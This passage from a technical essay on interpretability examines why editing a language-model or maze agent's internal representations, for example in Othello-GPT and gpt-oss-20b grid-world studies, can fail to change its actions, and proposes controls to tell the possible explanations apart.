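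In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ask which component of a language model is responsible when a later layer compensates for one that they removed. It could be the layer that did the work in the intact network or the one that took over. They suggest using the theory of "actual causality" developed by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Roughly, his theory allows us to hold other factors at their actual values before asking what would have happened without the supposed cause. Suppose a gardener watered a plant that a neighbour would otherwise have watered. If we hold fixed that the neighbour did nothing and take away the gardener's watering, the plant dies, so the watering was a cause.

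The test for self-repair follows the same reasoning. *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed the three main heads in GPT-2 small and held the backups at their outputs from the intact run. The model's preference for the right name then fell sharply, so the main heads had been important even though removing them alone reduced that preference only a little.

In the burning house example, holding the lightning fixed doesn't show that the burning depended on the other fire, because the lightning actually struck and would have burned the house by itself. The house survives only if both fires are prevented, and on one version of Halpern's definition the cause is the two fires together. Redundant copies need to be edited together for the same reason, because one unedited copy can be enough to produce the old behaviour.

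If an edit has no effect because the agent has a backup copy of the fact, the experimenter has learned that the edited copy wasn't needed on that occasion. The action may still depend on the fact through the backup.

### Recomputation in Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT, the eight-layer network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, is a good example of recomputation. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it and tested whether its predictions depended on an internal representation of the board. The network's only input is the sequence of moves so far, so it has to work out from them which squares are empty and which hold black or white discs.

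Probes that computed a simple weighted sum got the state of a square wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes with an extra layer of their own had an error rate as low as 1.7%, so Li and colleagues used these to build the edits. To flip a disc, they repeatedly adjusted the activations x in the direction that most reduced the probe's error L relative to the desired board B′:

x′ = x − α ∂L(probe(x), B′)/∂x,

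where α sets the size of each adjustment.

They made this edit only at the position of the latest move, but repeated it at every layer from a chosen starting layer to the last. They expected an edit at one layer to fail because each later layer can also take in information from earlier positions, where the activations still reflect the original board.

One illustrated case suggests that other copies do override edits. After a disc was flipped at the fifth layer, a probe on the sixth detected its original colour again. The network stopped reversing the edit after it was repeated at later layers. An experimenter who edited only the fifth layer might have seen no change in the predicted moves and concluded that the network didn't use its representation of the board.

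With the repeated edit, the network's predictions fitted the new board closely. Li and colleagues tested 1,000 positions that legal play could produce and 1,000 that it couldn't. For each, they compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal after the flip, and counted the illegal moves among the predictions and the legal moves missing from them.

| Type of position | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
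|---|---|---|
| Reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Not reachable by legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

These results came from editing five layers, starting at the fourth. The last edit changes activations that the network converts directly into scores for the possible moves, so part of the effect may not depend on the network's normal processing of the board. One could check this by stopping the edits a few layers earlier and seeing how well the new board persists.

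Othello-GPT also shows that redundant copies and recomputation aren't sharply distinct. The activations at earlier positions contain information about the board, so they could be called unedited copies, but they represent the board after earlier moves, and the network has to combine them with later moves to get the current board. The experimenter can test how much this route matters by blocking the latest position from reading the earlier ones after the edit. If the new value then persists, the old value was coming from those earlier positions.

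### Recomputation over time

In an agent with memory, recomputation can also happen between one step and the next. Suppose an agent stores the cheese's location as a number h, which is +1 for left and −1 for right, and updates it after each observation x according to

new h = 0.5 × old h + 0.5 × x.

An experimenter changes h from +1 to −1, but the real cheese is still on the left, so every new observation is +1. After one observation h is 0, after two it is 0.5, and after three it is 0.75. If the fork is three steps away, h will have nearly returned to its old value by the time the agent gets there.

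Editing right before the decision, or repeating the edit after every observation, avoids most of this problem. The experimenter can also choose a situation where the agent saw the cheese earlier but can no longer see it, so new observations can't directly restore its location.

### How strong is self-repair?

Most research on self-repair has measured the effect of removing a component rather than editing a fact. McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual-recall prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt, and found that a later attention layer often contributed more to the original answer than before. Some late MLP layers, which normally push the model's top answer down, also pushed it down less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these two responses together restored about 70% of the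 lost logit.

They also describe two simple networks in which removing a component has no effect, but for different reasons. In both, the component normally passes on the input u, and a later function adjusts it. In the self-repair network, the function adds nothing while the component works and supplies u if it fails, so the output is always u. In the erasure network, the function subtracts whatever the component passes on, so the output is always zero. The world-change control separates these cases because changing u changes the output of the self-repair network but not that of the erasure network.

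Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads in several models and measured the effect on ordinary text instead of one task. They defined self-repair as the actual change in the logit of the correct next word minus the change expected from losing the head's direct contribution. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many later heads across all the models, but it was partial on average and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the original loss, so removing the head improved the prediction.

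Part of the repair needed no backup at all. Before converting its activations into logits, a language model divides them by a number proportional to their overall size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division makes everything that remains larger. If S is that number before the removal and S′ is the number after it, the change in the logit is

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution.

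Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so the 2% change in scale has offset 0.19 of the 0.5 lost from the head. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this effect. An experimenter can detect it by repeating the edit with the scale held at its original value.

### Does the compensation switch on, or was it there all along?

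Researchers still disagree about what self-repair is. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), what looks like a backup switching on is usually a component that was opposing the signal from the start. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, which makes up for some of the loss.

They tested this in four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the effect on the answer. Instead of simply removing this signal, they varied it along a scale λ, where +1 is its normal value, 0 is halfway between its values for the true and false versions of the statement, and −1 is its value for the opposite version. If a backup switched on, its contribution should have stayed flat and then risen at some point. A standing opposition should instead give a straight line,

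contribution = constant + γλ,

with a negative slope γ. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at two others fairly well.

This scale is useful for interpreting representation edits because moving from +1 to −1 amounts to replacing one value with another. Suppose a signal contributes 2λ to the margin and the components that oppose it contribute −1.4λ. Replacing the value would lower the margin by 4 if the signal acted alone, but the opposing components reduce the drop to 1.2. They weaken the edit at every strength without ever cancelling it completely. A component that switches on, like the one in the toy network, can cancel a small edit completely but only part of a larger one. Testing a range of strengths can help distinguish these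 two cases.

If the opposing components always reduce the signal's effect by 70%, they do so both when an edit reverses the signal and when the cheese really moves and reverses it. They alone can't explain why an agent responds to a real change but not to an equally large edit, so the experimenter would still have to look for another copy of the cheese's location or a fault in the edit.

There is evidence that standing opposition is only part of the explanation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads one at a time from Pythia-410M, a small language model. As more heads were removed, suppression by other components faded almost to zero, which fits the account of Ahmad and colleagues. But the net response of the backup heads also grew. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to selected backups didn't reproduce this growth, so the backups were probably responding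 to changes that reached them through other components.

Ahmad and colleagues studied only one true-or-false task, apart from a smaller test on GPT-2 small. They chose components whose outputs were linked to words about truth or falsehood, so the share that opposed the signal may not be typical. They also found that in models with two main neurons, weakly editing both changed the opposing components more than the two single edits did combined. They attribute this to the signal that the other neuron still carries when only one is edited, which is another reason not to rely on single edits.

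### The evidence for copies in the maze network

Mini and colleagues describe the maze network's goal representations as redundant because 11 of its channels track the cheese. But a channel can track the cheese without affecting the mouse's actions, so the edits are stronger evidence of redundancy.

Editing all 11 channels steered the mouse better than editing channel 55 alone, with an average path probability of 0.695 compared with 0.647. These are per-step averages, so the difference compounds along a path. For a ten-step path with exactly these values, the chance of walking straight to the target would double, from 1.3% to 2.6%.

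Placing real cheese at the target steered the mouse better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other mechanisms for seeking cheese, beyond the 11 channels. This is plausible, but the edits were also cruder than real cheese. They set one activation per channel to a fixed value, whereas real cheese may change several neighbouring activations by different amounts. Each channel has only 16×16 activations to cover the maze's 25×25 squares, so an edit can't always mark a square exactly.

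To test whether the edit missed other copies or was just too crude, one could replace all of the activations in the 11 channels with those from a run with real cheese at the target. If that steered the mouse as well as real cheese did, there would be no need to suppose that other copies exist. If it did worse, patching the other 117 channels instead would show whether they carry enough information about the cheese to steer the mouse.

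These runs also don't show how strongly unedited copies counteract an edit, because Mini and colleagues first removed the cheese from the maze, so the other channels encoded no competing location. In other examples, they left the cheese in place and edited only channel 55. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the location encoded by the edit. The other ten channels were presumably still tracking the real cheese, but they didn't always override the edit. Similarly, changing one copy in the toy network from +1 to −3 would outweigh the other two and turn the mouse right. A strong edit to one copy can therefore succeed despite the others, though it may use activations that the network never normally produces.

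### Is editing every copy the same as changing the input?

If one edit has no effect, the experimenter can also edit a second site, then a third, and eventually replace everything the network computes from the input. The agent must then behave as if the input had changed. A critic could object that such a broad edit only repeats the world-change control and provides no evidence about the agent's internal representation. The objection also applies to language-model agents, where an experimenter who gets no effect from patching one layer can patch all of them.

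The critic is right that replacing all 32,768 activations in the maze network's layer reveals nothing that moving the cheese wouldn't. But replacing only the 11 cheese-tracking channels leaves the other 117 unchanged, including whatever they encode about the walls and the mouse's position. If the mouse then goes to the new location, the result shows that these 11 channels are enough to redirect it, which moving the real cheese can't show.

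A joint edit is more informative the less it changes besides the fact, and the same-value control measures how much else it changes. When Mini and colleagues replaced all 11 channels, the most likely action changed far more often when the new activations encoded a different cheese location than when they encoded the same one. Most of the edit's effect therefore depended on the location. If the action had changed equally often in both cases, the critic would have been right that the edit replaced much more than the location.

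Once a joint edit works, the experimenter can shrink it by leaving out one site at a time and putting a site back only if the effect disappears without it. When there are redundant copies, the order of removal can affect which sites remain, since either of two copies may be dispensable as long as the other is still edited. The remaining sites are enough to change the action, though other sets may also be enough.

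A joint edit is most useful when the fact isn't in the input, as with the top-right corner's association with cheese. If several parts of the network represent that association, editing them together may be the only way to test whether the mouse's choice depends on it.

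## A worked case: language-model agents in a grid world

In 2026, two teams edited the activations of gpt-oss-20b while it moved an agent around a small grid, and most of the edits left the action unchanged. Arghal and colleagues edited the model's representation of the position of the agent or its goal. Okcu and colleagues edited activations at the end of the model's reasoning, the text it writes before choosing a move. Neither team concluded that the edited information was irrelevant to the agent's choices. The checks in the previous sections support that caution and suggest that some of the edits could not have affected the action.

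### Patching a position from one grid into another

Arghal and colleagues used 7×7 grids, written as text with one token per square. For each grid they made a second version with the agent or the goal in a different place. They applied the filter described earlier, keeping only pairs in which the two versions had no best action in common and the agent chose a best action in both. They then patched activations from each version into the other.

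The researchers tried four edit sites: the whole grid, only the squares that differed, the short run of formatting tokens just before the reasoning, and the short run just after it. They had earlier used probes to decode a rough map of the grid from these formatting tokens. At each site, they patched layers 7, 15 and 23 separately, then all layers at once.

Patching one layer changed the predicted action in 0 of 456 runs, while patching all layers always changed it. In a control, patching between situations that called for the same action left the action unchanged in all 144 runs. The paper concludes that no single tested layer holds the information behind the choice of action, which fits the idea that this information is distributed across layers. It cites Choi and colleagues (2025), who found that probes can often read attributes of a prompt from individual layers, but that edits have to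 be spread more widely to have a measurable effect.

### What the choice of grids rules out

Because of this filter, every pair of grids includes a world-change control in which the agent's action changed with the position, so the position is relevant to the decision.

Luck can't account for many of the pairs that passed this filter, because the agent chose a best action 97.3% of the time on 7×7 grids. An agent that picked randomly among four directions would pass 1 time in 16 if each version had one best action.

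Pairs in which the goal's position changed are better evidence about the goal than pairs in which the agent's position changed. An agent heading for a fixed corner would also change direction if it started somewhere else, but it would ignore a change in the goal's position. Arghal and colleagues don't report how many pairs were of each kind, but this hardly matters because an agent that ignored the goal would not choose the best move so consistently.

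The filter also shows that the agent can act on the new position when that position is in the text. The explanation for the unchanged action must therefore lie in the edits, in something that overrode them, or in the measurement.

### How much 456 runs can show

If the 456 runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate at which behaviour changed would be 0.65%. They probably weren't independent. Three layers, four sites and two directions make 24 conditions, and 456 is 24 × 19, so the experiment may have consisted of 19 pairs of grids, each patched in all 24 ways, though the paper doesn't state this. If it did, the upper bound on the share of such pairs that would respond to at least one of the single-layer edits is about 15%. The same bound applies to each condition separately, such as patching the changed squares at layer 15, since each would have only 19 runs.

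The measure may also have hidden partial effects. Arghal and colleagues note that the probability of the chosen action is close to 1 after reasoning, so they don't use it to measure the agent's uncertainty. If that probability is 0.9999 and there is only one alternative, the logits of the two actions differ by 9.2. An edit that reduced that difference by 5 would lower the probability to 0.985 and leave the predicted action unchanged. An edit could therefore have a large effect on the logits without changing any actions, at least if it is made after the reasoning.

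### Edits that could not reach the action

The next check is whether each edit site could influence the action at all. gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers, according to a configuration file on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Hugging Face's model code numbers them from 0, so layer 23 is the last. Arghal and colleagues probably count the same way, because layers 7, 15 and 23 would then end the first, second and last thirds of the network.

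In a language model, information passes from one token to a later one only through attention, and no attention follows the last layer. If the edit replaces the output of layer 23, the last layer, at a grid square, the new value can't reach the token where the model emits its action. An edit to the same layer at the formatting tokens can't reach it either, because the model still has to write the beginning of its answer before it gets to the direction. If the conditions were evenly crossed, 152 of the 456 runs would have shown no change regardless of the agent's goal.

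The result itself supports this reading. At the token where the model emits the action, it converts the output of its last layer, layer 23, into scores for the possible actions. Replacing that output would have copied the action from the other grid. Since no single-layer edit changed the action, the layer 23 edits can't have replaced the output at that token.

The edits at layers 7 and 15 did have a limited path to the model's later reasoning. The model's attention layers alternate between reading the full text and reading only a window of 128 tokens (NVIDIA, *GPT OSS 20B Overview*, 2025). In the model code, the 12 odd-numbered layers read the full text, and only they can read the grid directly once the reasoning has moved more than 128 tokens past it. When one layer's output is edited, the full-text layers up to and including that layer have already read the old grid, so only the later ones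 can read the new one.

| Layer patched at the grid | Full-text layers that read the old grid | Full-text layers that can read the new grid |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 8 |
| 15 | 8 | 4 |
| 23 | 12 | 0 |

If the edit replaced a layer's input instead of its output, one more layer in each row would process the new grid, and even an edit at layer 23 could affect the action in a limited way. The code might show which was replaced, but Arghal and colleagues' overview of it describes only how to record and prepare activations and how to train and evaluate probes, and gives no command for patching.

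The whole-grid result at layer 7 is therefore the most informative of the single-layer results. Two thirds of the layers that can read the whole text would have read the new grid, but the action never changed.

### Why all-layer patching was bound to work

In both places where all-layer patching worked, it would have worked regardless of how the model stored the information, so its success is not evidence that the information is distributed across layers.

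In the main text, Arghal and colleagues report that patching all layers had an effect only at the grid tokens or at the token immediately before the action. The instructions that precede the grid are the same in both versions, so the model's activations there are the same too. If every grid token gets its activations from the other run at every layer, later tokens receive exactly what they would have if the text had contained the other grid. The edit therefore has the same effect as changing the input, and the filter had already selected cases in which changing the input changes the action.

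Patching all layers at the token immediately before the action includes patching the last layer, which copies the other run's action scores and therefore its answer. The edit would work even if the position had affected the action only through a single, much earlier layer.

These results still serve as positive controls for the patching code, but only for very large effects.

The control with 144 stable runs is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Arghal and colleagues don't state whether it patched one layer or all of them. Single-layer patches never changed the action even when they were supposed to, so stability under them would be weak evidence that patching doesn't damage the network. Patching all layers at the grid would amount to showing the agent another grid with the same best action, so a capable agent should give the same answer. The control also isn't quite a same-value control,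 because two grids can have the same best action even if the agent or the goal is in a different place.

### Distributed across layers or across tokens

After a single-layer edit, information about the position could remain in other layers, as Arghal and colleagues propose, or at other tokens. Their results suggest that it remains in both.

Patching the whole grid at layer 7 makes the later layers at the grid tokens compute exactly what they would for the new grid. The old position remains only in the tokens after the grid, which received it in the first few layers. This fits the paper's proposal fairly well.

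This explanation fits the formatting tokens less well. If patching all layers works only at the grid tokens or just before the action, it fails at the formatting tokens even though no layer was left unedited there. The paper's appendix describes all-layer patching as always effective, which is consistent with this only if it refers to the other sites. The model can still read the original grid from the text, so the formatting tokens may hold a copy of the map that the agent doesn't need.

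The probing results suggest the same thing. Arghal and colleagues decoded a map from the tokens just before the reasoning and worked out which moves would be best if the map were correct. On 7×7 grids, the agent's moves were best for the decoded map 90.1% of the time and for the true grid 97.3% of the time. Of the moves that were wrong for the decoded map, 86.6% were right for the true grid. The agent therefore seems to have better information about the grid than the probe can decode from these tokens. Some of the difference may be due to probe error, but an edit at these tokens may well have changed a copy of the map that has little effect on the decision.

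### Decisions fixed before the edit

The old position can also remain in the reasoning text. If the model has already written that the goal is above the agent and that it should go up, the model can generate later tokens from that conclusion without using the grid again.

Okcu and colleagues measured when the model settles on an action in a 9×9 grid with a key and a locked door. They interrupted the reasoning at up to 80 points per decision, forced the model to answer, and recorded the probability of each action. Across 1,276 decisions, the average probability of the action the model eventually chose rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter.

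An action counts as settled from the earliest point after which the preferred action doesn't change again. The median settling point was 0.49, about halfway through the reasoning. The preferred action changed six times on average before settling. In 753 decisions, the reasoning also contained an identifiable sentence in which the model explicitly committed to an action. The forced answers had nearly always settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens.

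An edit in the second half of the reasoning will therefore often come after the model has settled on an action. Here, "settled" means that the model's preference didn't change again, which Okcu and colleagues could know only in hindsight. Even when the eventual action had a probability above 0.9, there was an 8.9% chance that the preference would change again.

The information about position also becomes harder to read as the reasoning goes on. In Arghal and colleagues' poster, the share of goal squares that the probe identified fell from 83% before the reasoning to 56% after it, while a decoder trained to predict the agent's moves improved from 41.5% to 66.5% on the next move. After the reasoning, the model may have mostly finished using the position and be carrying forward the action instead. Editing the position at that point might not change the action, even if the position had determined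 it earlier.

Okcu and colleagues tested how much the reasoning text matters by combining the grid from one decision with reasoning from another that had led to a different action. Depending on how much of the transplanted reasoning they included, the model gave the action from that reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the action originally paired with the grid only 0.13 to 0.17. With about 90% of the reasoning included, the most likely action matched the reasoning in 68.9% of cases.

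Arghal and colleagues don't say whether the model wrote new reasoning after each patch or kept the old text. If it kept the old text, patching all layers at the grid would create much the same mismatch, with a new grid and old reasoning, and the action should often have stayed the same. It always changed, which suggests that the model wrote new reasoning or answered without any.

The single-layer results suggest the opposite. New reasoning varies, and if it changed the action by chance just 1% of the time, the probability of seeing no changes in 456 runs would be about 1%. The absence of changes is easier to explain if the old reasoning was kept in place. A procedure that always selects the most likely next token could also explain it, but only if the patches never changed the course of the reasoning. The null effect would be much stronger evidence that the old position survived elsewhere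 in the network if the agent reasoned afresh and still reached the old action despite the edit. If the old reasoning was kept, the result may only show that the agent follows a decision it has already written down.

### Edits to the last twelve tokens

Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the action by editing activations at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning. They chose this site because a probe there could predict the model's decisiveness, meaning how strongly its preference is concentrated on one action. They calculate it as

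decisiveness = 1 − H(π)/log 4,

where π is the set of probabilities for the four actions and H is its entropy, a measure of how spread out they are. Equal probabilities give 0, and certainty gives 1.

Decisiveness measures how strongly the model favours one action, regardless of which action it is. If the model gives "up" a probability of 0.97 and each other action 0.01, its decisiveness is 0.88, and it would be the same if "down" had the 0.97 instead. A site can therefore carry decisiveness without carrying the direction, let alone the position of the goal. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with decisiveness, but a prediction based on length alone reached 0.64, so the probe may partly have picked up how far the reasoning had got.

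| Intervention | Any change of action | Change to the intended action |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a direction associated with an action | not given | 3.6% |
| Adding a random direction of the same size | not given | 3.6% |
| Replacing a low-dimensional part of the activations | not given | 0% |
| Replacing the activations of all 12 tokens at the best layer | 25.0% | 20.8% |
| Skipping one component of one layer | up to 29.2% | no intended action |

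The steering direction did no better than random disturbance. Of the action changes produced by replacing all 12 tokens' activations, however, 83% (20.8/25.0) were to the action from the other run. If the replacement had only disturbed the network and each of the other three actions had been equally likely, the figure would have been about a third. The activations at these tokens therefore seem to carry some information about which action to take.

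These figures may come from a small sample. 5, 6 and 7 out of 24 pairs would give 20.8%, 25.0% and 29.2%, although larger samples could produce the same percentages. With 24 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the 20.8% figure would be about 9% to 40%. The 20.8% is also probably somewhat too high, because it comes from the best of the layers tested.

Changing the text worked much better. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence in which the model appears to recheck the grid and decide that its second choice is correct. The model switched to the suggested action in 100% of cases when the probability of the eventual action was below 0.7, and in 62.5% when it was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred action in only 9.6% of cases. The model can evidently abandon a preference that looks settled, so an early decision alone doesn't explain why the activation edits did so little.

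However, the comparison between text and activations isn't quite fair. An added sentence affects every layer at each of its tokens, while replacing the 12 tokens' activations affected one layer at a time. The replacement also left most of the reasoning in place. The 12 tokens are less than 1% of the median text, which had 1,480 tokens, and the model could recover its earlier conclusion from the rest. Finally, the added sentence names the action, so its success shows that the model follows a stated conclusion, but not that it would respond to a changed fact about the grid.

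Okcu and colleagues conclude only that the edits they tried don't reliably control the action. They don't infer that the representation is irrelevant to the action, because they tested only certain layers, directions and parts of the activations. They also had no positive control for steering edits, since they knew of no steering direction that reliably changes this model's action.

### The gap between what an agent represents and what it does

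Even a successful edit to what an agent represents may not change its action. Okcu and colleagues measure how far the agent's actions fall short of its own beliefs and preferences with a quantity they call the belief–action gap:

R = maxₐ E[v(s, a)] − E[v(s, a′)].

Here v and E have the same meaning as in the formula for the expected value of perfect state information, and a′ is the action the agent took. In their invented example, going right has an expected value of 2.47 and going up has one of 3.95. An agent that goes right has a gap of 3.95 − 2.47 = 1.48. Its uncertainty about the state doesn't justify going right, since going up had the higher expected value given that same uncertainty.

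Over 3,194 decisions, reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268. On states held out of the probe's training, the probe's accuracy at finding the agent's exact location fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. The agent's actions thus became more consistent with its decoded beliefs even though those beliefs became vaguer. The gap sizes depend on values that were fitted to the agent's choices and predicted them only moderately well, but reasoning also reduced the gap when a setting of the fitted model was varied.

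Asking the model about the grid gives more direct evidence. In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, the model correctly answered that the direction was blocked. Okcu and colleagues asked these questions in separate runs, so the model may have worked out the answer only when asked. They also examined 161 points in the reasoning where the preferred action changed from a best action to a worse one. At 66 of these points, all six of the model's answers about its current situation remained correct.

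In a separate grid with four rooms, the same kind of value model predicted the agent's own moves with 45.4% accuracy when fitted to them, and shortest-path moves with 96.0% accuracy when fitted to those. The activations therefore distinguish good moves from bad ones more clearly than the agent's behaviour does, although shortest-path moves may be more regular and so easier to predict.

If the agent can represent a direction as blocked and still go that way, it can also keep its old action after an edit has changed what it represents. An unchanged action in such a case is little evidence about the agent's goal. This explanation is less likely for the results of Arghal and colleagues, because they kept only grids on which the agent had used its information to choose a best action. It remains possible for the results of Okcu and colleagues, because the agent's preferred action was a best action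 at only 76.7% of the points where they forced an answer.

### Experiments that would separate the remaining explanations

The two main explanations for the unchanged behaviour in the study by Arghal and colleagues are that the old position remained in unedited layers and that old reasoning text had already determined the action. Three experiments would help tell them apart.

| Experiment | If the old position survives in unedited layers | If old reasoning text fixes the action |
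|---|---|---|
| Patch the whole grid at one layer, then have the model write new reasoning | The action usually stays the same | The action often changes |
| Patch the whole grid at all layers, but keep the old reasoning | The action changes | The action usually stays the same |
| Patch the grid at one layer, then at more and more layers, and force an answer without reasoning | The effect grows with the number of layers | One layer may already have a large effect |

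Both explanations could be partly right, so it would be best to record how far the edit shifts the logit difference between the old and new actions and compare that with the shift from changing the grid itself. For the third experiment, the researchers would have to select the grids again, because the model may not choose a best action in both versions when it has to answer immediately.

Researchers could also patch one layer and then prevent later tokens from attending to the old reasoning. If the action changes, the old reasoning was keeping it the same. A control that blocks the same amount of unrelated text would show whether the blocking itself causes the change.

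Using more grids would also tighten the upper bound. Sixty separate pairs with no change would lower it to about 5%, a third of the bound for 19 pairs. Reporting moved goals and moved agents separately would help, as would leaving out layer 23 wherever an edit to it cannot affect the action.

Okcu and colleagues could start by replacing the activations of all 12 tokens at every layer. If that works about as well as adding a sentence, the previous edits probably covered too few layers. If it still redirects only about a fifth of the actions, the old choice more likely comes from the agent's earlier reasoning, and they could extend the replacement further back.

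A positive control would make the steering results easier to interpret. A possible starting point is Neuronpedia's *gpt-oss-20b* (2025), which has a large collection of features extracted from the model's activations and a tool for steering with them. If steering with a feature reliably changed which way the agent moves, it would show what a working edit looks like at the same site. A low-dimensional edit that changed the action would need the further check described in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, because it might work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

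Neither study has yet edited a fact about the world within the model's reasoning. Researchers could find the sentence that gives the goal's coordinates, replace them with the coordinates from the other grid, delete everything after that sentence, and let the model continue. If the agent then heads for the new location, its action depends on the location written in its reasoning. If it still heads for the old one, the reasoning after the edit should show whether the model read the grid again and corrected the coordinates.

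## When a null effect supports the conclusion that the goal does not depend on the fact

If the experimenter has done the earlier checks and found no fault in the situation, the measurement or the edit, and no other copy of the fact, irrelevance becomes a better explanation of the null effect. But "the fact is irrelevant" can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence. The agent's goal may not depend on the fact, the fact may not bear on this particular decision, or the agent may use the fact through a representation other than the one the experimenter edited.

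### Three claims about irrelevance

The broadest claim is that the goal doesn't depend on the fact at all. The mouse that Langosco and colleagues trained with the cheese always in the corner seems to be an example, since it went to the corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a belief-desire-action principle that makes an edit relevant to this claim. Roughly, a system desires whatever its actions would bring about if its beliefs were true. An edit might give a mouse the false belief that the cheese is on the right, and the mouse might still turn left. If the belief were true, turning left would take the mouse away from the cheese, so by this principle it isn't trying to reach the cheese.

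A null effect at one fork isn't enough, because the mouse might seek cheese elsewhere. The experimenter needs null effects from a wide range of situations in which the agent could act on the new value. If the agent reliably follows the fact in even one kind of situation, the claim is false.

A fact can also matter to the goal without bearing on the decision at hand. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rat looking for food in a maze. The texture of the walls generally makes no difference to the rat, but it might if the rat were looking for a place to climb out. Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of Othello moves, may be a real case. Yetman reports that late in a game the network often computes its next move before it computes the state of the board, probably because almost every empty square is then a legal move. Flipping a disc in its internal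 board at that stage might change very little, although the network does use the board earlier in the game. To support the claim that a fact matters to the goal but not to a particular decision, the experimenter needs a world-change control at that decision, where the action should stay the same, and another elsewhere, where it should change.

Finally, the agent may use the fact but get it from somewhere other than the edited representation. The map that probes can read from gpt-oss-20b's formatting tokens may be an example, because the model can still get the information from the grid itself. The action should then change if the input is changed or the fact is edited at some other site, but not if only this representation is edited.

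Even then, the agent may still use the edited representation. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) studied how the attention heads of GPT-2 small help it complete a sentence with the right one of two names. They replaced the output of one head, L9H9, with its output on a sentence with unrelated names, and the preference for the right name fell by only 0.294 logits. They then ran the model on the sentence with unrelated names and restored only that head's original output. The preference rose by 2.575 logits, more than for any other head. The difference, 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281, measures how much the head's effect depends on the rest of the network. An experimenter who had only replaced the output might have thought that the head did very little.

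When the two directions give such different results, a null effect in one of them is poor evidence that the network doesn't use the site.

Deleting a representation can also give a different result from replacing it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) reports a site in a trained network where patching in a new value flipped the output, but deleting the site's contribution left most answers correct because other copies of the representation remained. A null effect is therefore weaker evidence that a site is unused when it comes from deletion than when it comes from replacement.

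### Whether an unused state is a representation

Philosophers disagree about whether a state can represent a fact if nothing in the system uses it. According to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a pattern of activations that represents something must carry information about it, the network must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent. The paper interprets the second condition to mean that representations cause the network's behaviour. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also discusses these conditions for neural networks.

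On this view, it makes little sense to conclude that an agent represents the cheese's location but never uses that representation. If a well-made edit has no effect on anything the agent does, the edited activations vary with the location but don't represent it.

Baker and colleagues allow more than one definition, distinguishing states that merely carry information, states that carry useful information in a usable format, and states that affect later processing. A state can affect later processing without affecting behaviour. For example, working-memory neurons may hold information that the memory system uses but the animal never has a reason to act on. Baker and colleagues also describe someone who has memorised a foreign phrase without knowing what it means. The memory has little influence on how that person responds to the language until they learn more of it.

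An agent could similarly store the cheese's location for a later decision. An edit would then change the agent's memory but not its next action. The experimenter can check for this by recording activations after the edit and following the agent for longer. If those activations change but the action doesn't, the experimenter can conclude that the fact doesn't affect this action, but not that the agent doesn't use it at all.

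Researchers also disagree about whether to define representation relative to a single task. The philosopher Harding does so, but Yetman objects that this explains too little. Someone can use a map of Toronto to get between any two points in the city, so the map should help explain all of those journeys. On Yetman's broader definition, a null effect in one task doesn't rule out that the edited state is a representation, since the agent may use it in other tasks.

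### What each control should show

The table gives the result to expect from each control under each explanation of the null effect. "Follows" means the action changes to suit the new value. The positive control has an effect as small as the smallest effect of interest, the fresh probe reads later layers, and the joint edit covers every copy the experimenter has found.

| Explanation | World-change control | Positive control | Fresh probe after the edit | Stronger edit | Joint edit |
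|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal doesn't depend on the fact | no change | effect | new value | no change | no change |
| The fact doesn't bear on this decision | no change | effect | new value | no change | no change |
| The agent can't act on the new value | no change | effect | new value | no change | no change |
| The action depends on a cue that changes with the fact | follows | effect | new value | no change | no change |
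| The edit was too weak | follows | effect | between old and new | follows | may follow |
| The edit had the wrong content or site | follows | effect | old value | no change | no change |
| A known copy or recomputation overrode the edit | follows | effect | old value at some sites | may follow | follows |
| An undiscovered copy overrode the edit | follows | effect | new value wherever tested | may follow | may follow |
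| Self-repair offset the edit | follows | effect | new value | may follow | may follow |
| The measure was too insensitive | follows | no effect | new value | may follow | may follow |

These are the simplest expectations, and several explanations may be true at once. The table omits the same-value control because it should show no change in every row, and the random control because its result depends more on the site than on the explanation.

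The first three rows are identical, so no control in the table can show whether the fact is irrelevant to the goal, whether it is irrelevant only to this decision, or whether the agent was unable to act. To separate the first two explanations, the experimenter has to repeat the world-change control in other situations. To test the third, they can remove the obstacle, for example by opening a direct route to the new location.

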